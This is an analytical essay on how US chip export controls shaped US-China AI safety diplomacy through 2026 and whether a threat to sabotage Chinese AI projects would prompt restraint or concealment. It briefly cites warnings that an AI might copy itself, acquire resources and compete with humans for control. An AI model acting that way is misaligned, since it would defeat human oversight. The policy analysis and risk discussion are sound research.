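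The proposal did affect the argument about AI safety, at least in Hu's columns. On 12 September Amodei called for slowing the pace of advanced AI, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Hu wrote the next day that this was no sudden awakening of conscience. He accepted that American AI might be getting out of control, but he blamed that on the way Americans had built it and argued that Amodei wanted more than safety. His reasons for distrust included the chip embargo, the espionage threats and Stokes's discussion of destroying Chinese data centres. A reader who agreed with Hu would see an American request for restraint as another attempt to hold China back, even if the person making it had nothing to do with the threats.

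## Chip controls and the US-China talks on AI limits

The chip controls may have made it harder for the United States and China to agree on limits for dangerous AI, if Chinese officials distrust American calls for restraint as much as Hu Xijin does. The best evidence is that at the two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side reportedly refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls.

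### What happened in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the cyberspace regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office.

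Two years later, The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reported that America had sent security officials and technical experts to the talks, while China had sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its controls on advanced chips. The article cites anonymous people familiar with the talks, who were probably American.

Neither government described a refusal at the time. According to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote that both sides had presented their views on AI's risks and governance, and that China had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and did not mention chips. Diplomats write such statements politely, and the Biden administration wanted the talks to look worthwhile, so the statements don't disprove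 the magazine's report. But they make a complete refusal unlikely. The Chinese officials probably set out prepared positions on AI risk, protested about the controls and declined to go into technical detail.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give a similar account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They think the talks drifted into politics and trade because American technical experts faced Chinese foreign policy officials. This may exaggerate the mismatch, because the Chinese science ministry and cyberspace regulator both deal with AI, though they may have sent administrators rather than engineers.

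Before the meeting, a US official told reporters that policies to protect American technology were not up for discussion (South China Morning Post, 2024). The Chinese delegation therefore arrived knowing that it would get no concessions on chip controls.

Chinese scholars complained about the controls but did not say that China would discuss AI safety only in return for chips. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University said the Chinese delegation had raised American restrictions because the United States was turning AI into a weapon to preserve its lead. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said China still hoped to cooperate. If Beijing had wanted to publicize such a condition, Global Times would have been an obvious place to do so.

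### The nuclear statement and the long gap

In November 2024 Biden and Xi declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. US chip controls were still in force, and Washington tightened them again the next month. If Beijing had made lifting the controls a condition for any understanding on AI, it dropped that condition within six months and received nothing in return.

Julian Gewirtz, former senior director for China at the National Security Council, described Beijing's change of position in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. When the Biden administration first tried to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda, Beijing gave it "the cold shoulder", partly because of the export controls. Chinese officials later decided that the world expected the two biggest AI powers to show leadership, and that talking had little downside. Gewirtz has a reason to present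 his colleagues' persistence as successful, but he admits that the controls were an obstacle, which in his account delayed the talks but didn't prevent them.

The nuclear statement was modest, though. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Each already wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to say so. So Beijing was willing to declare a shared principle while the chip controls were in place, but the statement does not show whether it would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

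Formal talks then lapsed until 2026, and chips were not the main reason. Gewirtz says senior members of the new Trump administration mocked AI safety and did not want a dialogue about it. Xi, by contrast, told Trump in autumn 2025 that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. During this gap, the longest in the talks, Washington decided to allow sales of the H20 and H200 chips.

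### The dialogue of May 2026

American officials became interested in AI talks with China again after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes in software that the company withheld it from the public. In Beijing that May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of the need to "check brakes before setting off".

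Washington had approved some H200 sales to China by then, which might have eased tensions. But Beijing was keeping most of those chips out, so it is very unlikely to have demanded them as a condition for talks.

Concordia summarised four Chinese expert views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in AI Safety in China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and recommended narrow topics, such as methods for testing models and channels for reporting incidents. She warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear understanding to other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures for assessing risk. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International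 Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University attached the clearest conditions. She wanted the two sides to exchange information on equal terms and said China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks the United States defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

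In Concordia's summaries, none of the four experts asked Washington to lift the chip controls first. Cai came closest, because renting cloud services abroad is one way Chinese companies get access to restricted chips. Concordia works on AI safety and may have chosen experts who favoured the talks. Others in China were warier of the talks. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) read a People's Daily commentary of 1 June as attaching conditions to the dialogue. Commentary from Cai's own centre at Fudan University discussed the summit alongside new American moves on chips. These included a bill in Congress to align allies' controls on chipmaking machines, and an Anthropic report, released during the leaders' meeting, that warned of loopholes in the existing rules.

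American specialists disagreed about whether such moves would hurt the talks. The analyst Paul Triolo objected to Anthropic's public description of Chinese progress as dependent on loopholes and illicit copying. He wrote that this approach "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier," as quoted in Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants tighter controls and believes they would not rule out cooperation on safety. But he also wants the dialogue to produce agreements that place "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest ones on American AI. This is close to what Cai feared. A Chinese official who read both recommendations could easily conclude that they had the same purpose.

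### The calls to slow down, and Beijing's answer

American executives have proposed a slowdown in AI development, a much more ambitious step than exchanging testing methods. Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed, argued that the leading AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that, along with a slowdown, Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from reaching China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. The two requests fit together for anyone who shares his view that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, because with the controls in place American companies could slow down without letting China overtake them. For Beijing, the plan meant that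 the Americans would choose their own pace while China stayed behind.

Within two days, Beijing rejected Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. The foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering and objected to his request for continued chip restrictions, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that stoking fear and confrontation would damage the global governance of AI. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)). The editorial also argued that shutting China out of global AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of the technology (Anadolu Agency's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği"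 görüyor* (2026)).

Other Chinese critics questioned the companies' motives. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that the companies wanted to protect their market dominance, since they were still buying computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public. Many people outside China had similar doubts.

No American official had offered China a slowdown. Trump also opposed one, and said of the American lead, "frankly I want to keep it that way", according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). Beijing's response is therefore good evidence of how it reacts to a proposal that includes an embargo, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to an offer of equal limits on both sides.

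### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay naming six principal risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that Chen put risks to social stability first, fearing that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could undermine it. He put cyberattacks that steal sensitive data second. He did not mention human extinction, which had dominated the American debate that week.

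Chen also named two American models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). A minister with that fear might well see slowing Chinese development as dangerous, because China would need capable models of its own to find and repair the security holes those models could exploit.

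Although he did not mention extinction, Beijing has acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. A safety framework drawn up under the cyberspace regulator warned in September 2024 that a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

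Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden official, thinks China's stated concern about AI safety is a performance meant to embarrass the Americans. But China also imposes rules on its own developers, which is hard to explain if the concern is only a performance. Those developers' practices do give his view some support. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who follows the Chinese debate closely, says Chinese developers test their models for the most serious risks far less than American ones do.

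### Chips, suspicion or other interests?

Chinese commentators often mention the controls, usually as proof of American intentions. Sun Chenghao told AFP that China worries that "security" may become a tool for restricting its technology. The October 2022 rules, which Washington justified on grounds of national security, could be cited to support that worry. But the suspicion predates the controls. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. He traces their wariness partly to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, and thinks officials fear a deal that would lock China into second place. Lifting the controls would remove one argument for this view, but the history and the technological gap would remain.

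Beijing also has reasons unrelated to the United States for rejecting a slowdown. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says the government sees AI as something like electricity or the car, enormously useful and manageable through regulation. A government with that view would want to regulate how people use AI but would see little reason to slow AI development.

Yet some influential people in China have been open to slowing down. At an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow its development, The Economist reported. Chinese diplomats had also floated a pause. This suggests that Beijing's answer to Amodei had much to do with his terms and with who was proposing them. In his case, suspicion can't be separated from the chip controls, because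 his plan included them.

### Agreements while the controls stayed

The two governments resumed negotiations on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, calls these controls the subject that Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

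Washington had taken much the same position before Geneva, but this time the result was different. Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold the next round of their AI dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the Chinese statement gave few details.

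A harder test came in November. On Monday the 16th, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Beijing kept talking despite the new chip rule, although it had ended climate talks with the United States in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

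These agreements require very little of either side. Neither government has announced a way to check whether the other keeps humans involved, and an alert channel works only if officials choose to use it. Distrust is only one reason the results are so limited. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that even willing leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies that can evaluate models, agree on thresholds and follow up. Trump was also reluctant, and had said in September that he did not want new guardrails that might endanger the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

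### Safety work outside the official talks

In February 2025, two months after the United States tightened its chip export rules again, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. It describes itself as a counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the launch as an important sign of how the Chinese debate was changing, though little was public about the association. American pressure had evidently not made AI safety too politically sensitive to pursue in China. Beijing may also have had a diplomatic motive, because an international network of such institutes had started three months earlier without China.

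Track 2 dialogues, in which scholars and former officials meet without government authority, also continued. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes unofficial meetings about losing control of AI, held in Shanghai and Beijing shortly before the May summit. Participants have acknowledged the chip dispute. The Tsinghua centre introduced a podcast on these exchanges by describing "intense competition, expanding controls, and insufficient mutual trust" (Tsinghua CISS).

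How much such meetings can achieve is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* asked two groups which topics an official dialogue could make progress on. Specialists in US-China relations gave better than even odds to only two, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Track 2 participants were more optimistic about almost every topic. They may know more about what their Chinese counterparts would accept, but people who expect nothing from such talks are also less likely to join them. The Economist's sources say the technical experts needed for real progress are often absent.

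### Grievance, bargaining tactic or excuse

The reported demand in Geneva could have been a sincere grievance. If so, we would expect Chinese officials to raise the controls at every meeting, even with no hope of a concession, and to become less cooperative after each new restriction. They did protest in 2024, and Gewirtz's account of their early coldness fits this explanation. But in November 2026 they reached an agreement within days of a severe new rule, which does not fit well.

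If Beijing were refusing to talk as a bargaining tactic, it should have named the controls it wanted lifted and the limits on AI it would accept in return. Nobody has reported such an offer, although diplomats would probably make one in private. Refusing to talk is also useful only when the other side badly wants the talks. The Biden administration did, so the tactic made some sense in Geneva, but it would have been useless in 2025, when Washington had no interest in the subject. By September 2026 Bessent was asking for an alert system, and He Lifeng was discussing AI, tariffs and trade with the same American officials. China had a good opportunity to demand chips in exchange, but it agreed to the system without any public US concession on chips. Beijing also had much more leverage over export controls through its rare earths than through refusing AI talks.

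The demand may also have been an excuse. As late as September 2025, people involved in Chinese AI policy told Sheehan that safety was on their agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. Officials without a settled position in May 2024 would have found it easier to complain about chips than to answer detailed questions about dangerous models. If the demand was an excuse, their reluctance should have faded once they had their own reasons to worry, whatever happened to the controls. It did fade, and Mythos gave them such a reason. This explanation fits the later record best, though there is little evidence of what Chinese officials were thinking in Geneva.

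The controls could still obstruct a more demanding agreement. The Economist suggests a formal deal to share the results of safety tests would probably require inspections, or reports to an international body on data-centre activity. Some Chinese companies have obtained banned chips through smugglers or rented them abroad. An honest account of China's computing power would show Washington where to enforce its rules next, which would give Beijing a practical reason to refuse inspections even if it believed the Americans cared only about safety.

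## How far a chip embargo resembles a threat of sabotage

No government is known to have seriously threatened China's AI projects with sabotage, so anyone who predicts a nationalist backlash to such a threat has to reason largely from the chip controls. The comparison is useful only if refusing to sell China chips is enough like threatening to wreck what it has built with them.

### Refusing to sell and threatening to destroy

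An embargo withholds goods that belong to someone else, whereas sabotage damages property China has already paid for and may kill people working at the site. Beijing answered the chip controls with its own controls on rare earths, but Hu Xijin wanted to answer a strike with missiles. The distinction between an embargo and sabotage is not always clear. Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile supply chain for AI hardware among the weak points through which a powerful state could disrupt a rival's project, so on their account cutting off chips could be a kind of sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts export controls in a separate category, with sanctions and proxy wars. The kill switch that Beijing suspected in Nvidia's chips falls between an embargo and sabotage.

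The October 2022 rules set numerical limits, so a Chinese company could look up what it was allowed to buy, and Nvidia designed chips to fit under them. A threat of sabotage would lack that clarity if the state making it were vague about what would trigger an attack, as Hendrycks and Khoja think is sometimes wise. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and that no rival seems keen to test the limit. Vagueness may well deter rivals, but it would leave Chinese planners guessing how big a data centre they could safely build. If the warning were private, only a few security officials would know about it and explain it to the leader. The ZTE ban was public, so engineers, editors and professors could all argue about what it meant.

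An embargo also works slowly, which gave China years to stockpile and look for substitutes, whereas bombing can destroy a data centre in a day. Sabotage can be slow too, if hackers gradually spoil a model's training and its engineers blame their own mistakes. But slow pressure is not always safer. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), recalls that strategic desperation drove Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and an American oil embargo that summer was a large part of the reason.

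The legal difference between an embargo and sabotage is large. China has challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization, but governments have wide freedom to decide what their companies sell abroad. Mueller notes that a war to forestall an imminent attack may be legal, but a war to stop a danger that might arise later usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence is itself aggression, which would make sabotage self-defence. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence that way, but they expect norms to change. Until norms change, Beijing could present sabotage as a crime against China, which would make giving in harder to defend at home.

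Everyone knows who imposed an export control. There was also little doubt about who hit Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) attributes the damage at three sites to Iranian drones. A corrupted training run is much harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not depend on tracing it, because the risk of losing a project should discourage a government whoever causes the loss. They may be right about deterrence, but they do not account for the effects of suspicion inside China. After one credible threat, any fire, power cut or failed training run could look like American sabotage, and the engineers responsible would have a strong incentive to blame the United States.

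In one respect a threat of sabotage leaves more room for compromise than the embargo did. Washington never publicly named a step that Beijing could take to end the main chip controls, so accepting them gained China nothing and self-reliance was the obvious response. The threat in MAIM is, in principle, conditional, because a government that stops the dangerous project avoids the attack. But Beijing would have to believe that stopping would prevent it. Mueller cites the political scientist Reid Pauly on this "assurance dilemma", in which a state has little reason to obey a threat if it expects punishment either way. Chinese officials who watched the H20 chip lose and regain its licence within three months would have doubts. Stopping the project would presumably not end the chip controls either.

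### Who would gain in Beijing

The embargo helped Chinese companies find buyers, Naura for its machines and Huawei for its chips, and both now have a commercial interest in self-reliance that would outlast the controls. A threat of sabotage would mostly create a need to guard sites and keep secrets. Mueller lists ways to protect an AI project: intercepting attacks, hiding facilities, misleading the enemy about them, hardening them, and building spare capacity. Much of this is work for the army and the security services. He also points out that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains, so those in charge of protection could always argue that more protection was needed.

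Huawei would probably gain again, because fear of hidden functions in foreign chips favours Chinese ones under both an embargo and a threat of sabotage. The difference is clearer for private AI companies. The embargo reduced their supply of chips but left them largely free to publish their models and, until November 2026, to rent computers abroad. A government that expected sabotage would have reason to restrict both. Chinese developers' openly released models give American intelligence some view of their progress, as Jason Ross Arnold observes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and a security official would consider that a leak.

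Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek might therefore want an agreement to remove the threat, whereas Huawei and SMIC have less reason to want the embargo lifted. So a threat of sabotage could give integrationists more allies than the chip controls did, though companies might not dare to speak up against the security services.

There is very little evidence for any of this. Hu's call for more nuclear warheads fits, but he is one retired editor.

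### If Beijing learned of a credible threat

Suppose that in 2027 a Chinese company lets AI systems design their own successors, with hardly any human involvement, at a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion". They consider it the most likely way for one country to become dominant, and think it could also cause humans to lose control of the technology. Suppose American officials then privately tell Beijing that they will disable the project unless it stops. A week later the cooling system fails for several hours, and China's leaders conclude that the warning was serious.

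On the path to restraint, the leaders learn that nobody can protect the site soon. Hendrycks and Khoja think every leading AI project is in roughly this position today, because the data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and most laboratories have poor security. Scientists who already worried about losing control of AI support a pause. Beijing offers to stop the automated research if American companies do the same and each side can check on the other. Delaney suggests that a government could avoid seeming to submit by saying it was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. Xi has already said that AI should remain under human control, so this explanation would have some precedent. The deal might eventually become as strict as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to halt AI's advance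 before any system can automate AI research.

On the path to concealment, the leaders respond to the same warning by handing the project to the security services, which divide the training among several sites, put some of it underground and forbid staff to publish or travel. The security services may also spread false reports that the project is going badly, which Arnold thinks would be a rational way to avoid sabotage. American analysts notice only that a leading laboratory has gone quiet. If a rival hardened its project and refused to negotiate despite repeated warnings, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of its hostile intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

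| Question | Restraint requires Beijing to believe | Concealment requires Beijing to believe |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the project to China itself? | Its engineers might lose control of the AI | They can keep control |
| Can China protect it? | Not in time | Yes, by hiding or dispersing it |
| What will American developers do? | Stop as well, and prove it | Carry on in secret |
| What follows if China stops? | The threat ends | Washington makes new demands |
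| How will it look at home? | Like China's own decision | Like surrender |

The chip controls have made the beliefs behind concealment more plausible on the third and fourth questions, because they led Chinese officials to expect Washington to change its terms. They may also have made projects easier to hide. A shortage of chips pushes developers to train models with less hardware, and a project that needs less hardware is harder to find. Arnold writes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers when it released its R1 model in January 2025, partly because it had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. But much of the training of the best Chinese models has taken place on rented computers in other countries, which Beijing can't bury or guard. Bringing the work home would mean using weaker chips or the few good ones Beijing has let in.

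The embargo could also cause a false alarm. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is rushing towards superintelligence, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Chinese companies have been stockpiling chips since 2018 for a third reason, fear of the next ban.

Beijing could follow both paths at once, as it did in 1969. After border clashes that year, Soviet officials let it be known that they were considering a strike on China's nuclear sites. The threat led Beijing to open border talks with Moscow that October, but not to restrain its nuclear programme. Beijing also moved senior leaders out of the capital and went on building factories in the remote interior.

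### Can threats lead to an agreement?

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. In their view, espionage and the ability to sabotage provide this from the start, and inspections could gradually take over. The official talks so far give this argument some support, since without such pressure Washington and Beijing have agreed only on measures that neither can check.

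Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized the idea in a RAND commentary in March 2025, and Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They do not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is now very concentrated, so an attacker would not need to hit hundreds of sites. Hackers could also plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave its owners afraid to use it for anything military. These points answer the objection if the aim is to delay a project by some months, but stopping a determined superpower for good would take much more.

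The RAND commentary also expressed doubt that a threat would deter, because a government that gives up its project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged, and so may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined government would avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and would have to divert resources from research to protection. But spending on protection is a first step toward concealment, so they partly concede what critics fear.

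The other main objection is that MAIM would be unstable. No obvious threshold separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one, and intelligence about the other side's progress will be poor. The three RAND researchers warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments in any race to superintelligence, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce the danger. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to talk. They are right that MAIM does not create the underlying fear, but announcing it as a policy could still make matters worse, since each government would then know that the other was preparing to attack. Arnold describes a resulting spiral in which a state strikes first because it expects an attack.

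Whether China would feel threatened enough to take part at all is the subject of Delaney's review. He imagines the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, and estimates three probabilities, each assuming the one before:

- 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only America had superintelligence
- 60 percent that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
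- 60 percent that Washington would back down and not risk a world war

These figures multiply to about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgements, but his reasons are useful. China might not feel threatened in time, because influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. It might also expect to copy American advances quickly. Mazarr adds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not think China is nearing a point of decisive disadvantage, and they care as much about using AI as about having the best model. Delaney counters that China watches American AI closely and would probably have months or years to notice the danger.

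His third estimate matters most for a threat against China, but it does not apply well there. He expects Washington to give way partly because American voters do not care much about AI dominance and would hate a nuclear war, and China's leaders do not face such voters. He also warns that hawks in Washington might prevail because negotiating would look weak, which could happen just as easily in Beijing.

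Threats could also create the race they are meant to prevent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if it believes a race is under way. They see little so far of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. If Americans seemed willing to bomb AI facilities, a Chinese leader who had thought of AI as something like electricity would have to reconsider that view.

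Later proposals drop the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and harden them so that an attack would achieve little. He would combine this with better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Under either plan, China could protect its data centres without having been threatened, so its security agencies would have a weaker case for taking over.

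Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough when trust is so low. His plan also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and he accepts that a single sharp threshold could bring back the temptation to strike. Frelinger and Mueller say their resilience strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI, so it offers little to people whose main fear is that humans will lose control of AI.

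The two camps disagree most directly about hardening AI projects against attack. Mazarr finds a well-protected project reassuring because nobody is tempted to attack it, while Hendrycks and Khoja find it alarming because nobody can stop it. Mueller's chapter partly supports Mazarr, since most protective measures add little to a country's power to attack others. But Mueller also accepts that a government cannot both make its AI as safe as possible from attack and reassure a rival by leaving it vulnerable. Whether the reassurance or the alarm matters more depends on which Beijing fears more, being attacked or facing an American project it could not stop.

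### A threat that runs both ways

The chip controls began as one-sided pressure, and China had no effective response until 2025, when it used its control of rare earths. MAIM would threaten both countries from the start, because *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies it to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Arnold thinks spying may even be easier for China than for the United States, because Western laboratories are so poorly protected.

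This could make restraint easier to accept in Beijing. A leader who gave up a project because Washington had given up its own would look like an equal, as Soviet leaders did in nuclear arms control, rather than the victim of another unequal treaty. Chinese negotiators would also have something to trade. In November 2025 each government suspended its latest trade restrictions after both had shown they could harm the other, and a similar exchange over AI projects is at least conceivable.

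But the Chinese agencies that would carry out a mutual threat are the ones that would gain power from it, and an agreement would leave their hackers and saboteurs with less to do. Mueller also doubts that Beijing would necessarily want to use such a threat. It might prefer to let the Americans build advanced AI first, steal what it could and put it to better use. Sabotaging American projects would then slow China down too.

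The chip embargo would also make a mutual halt less equal than it sounds. If both countries stopped today, American developers would be some months ahead and have far more computing power, and the controls would help preserve both advantages. To persuade Chinese officials that a halt was not meant to lock their country into second place, Washington might have to negotiate over the chip controls, which it has so far refused to do in talks on AI.
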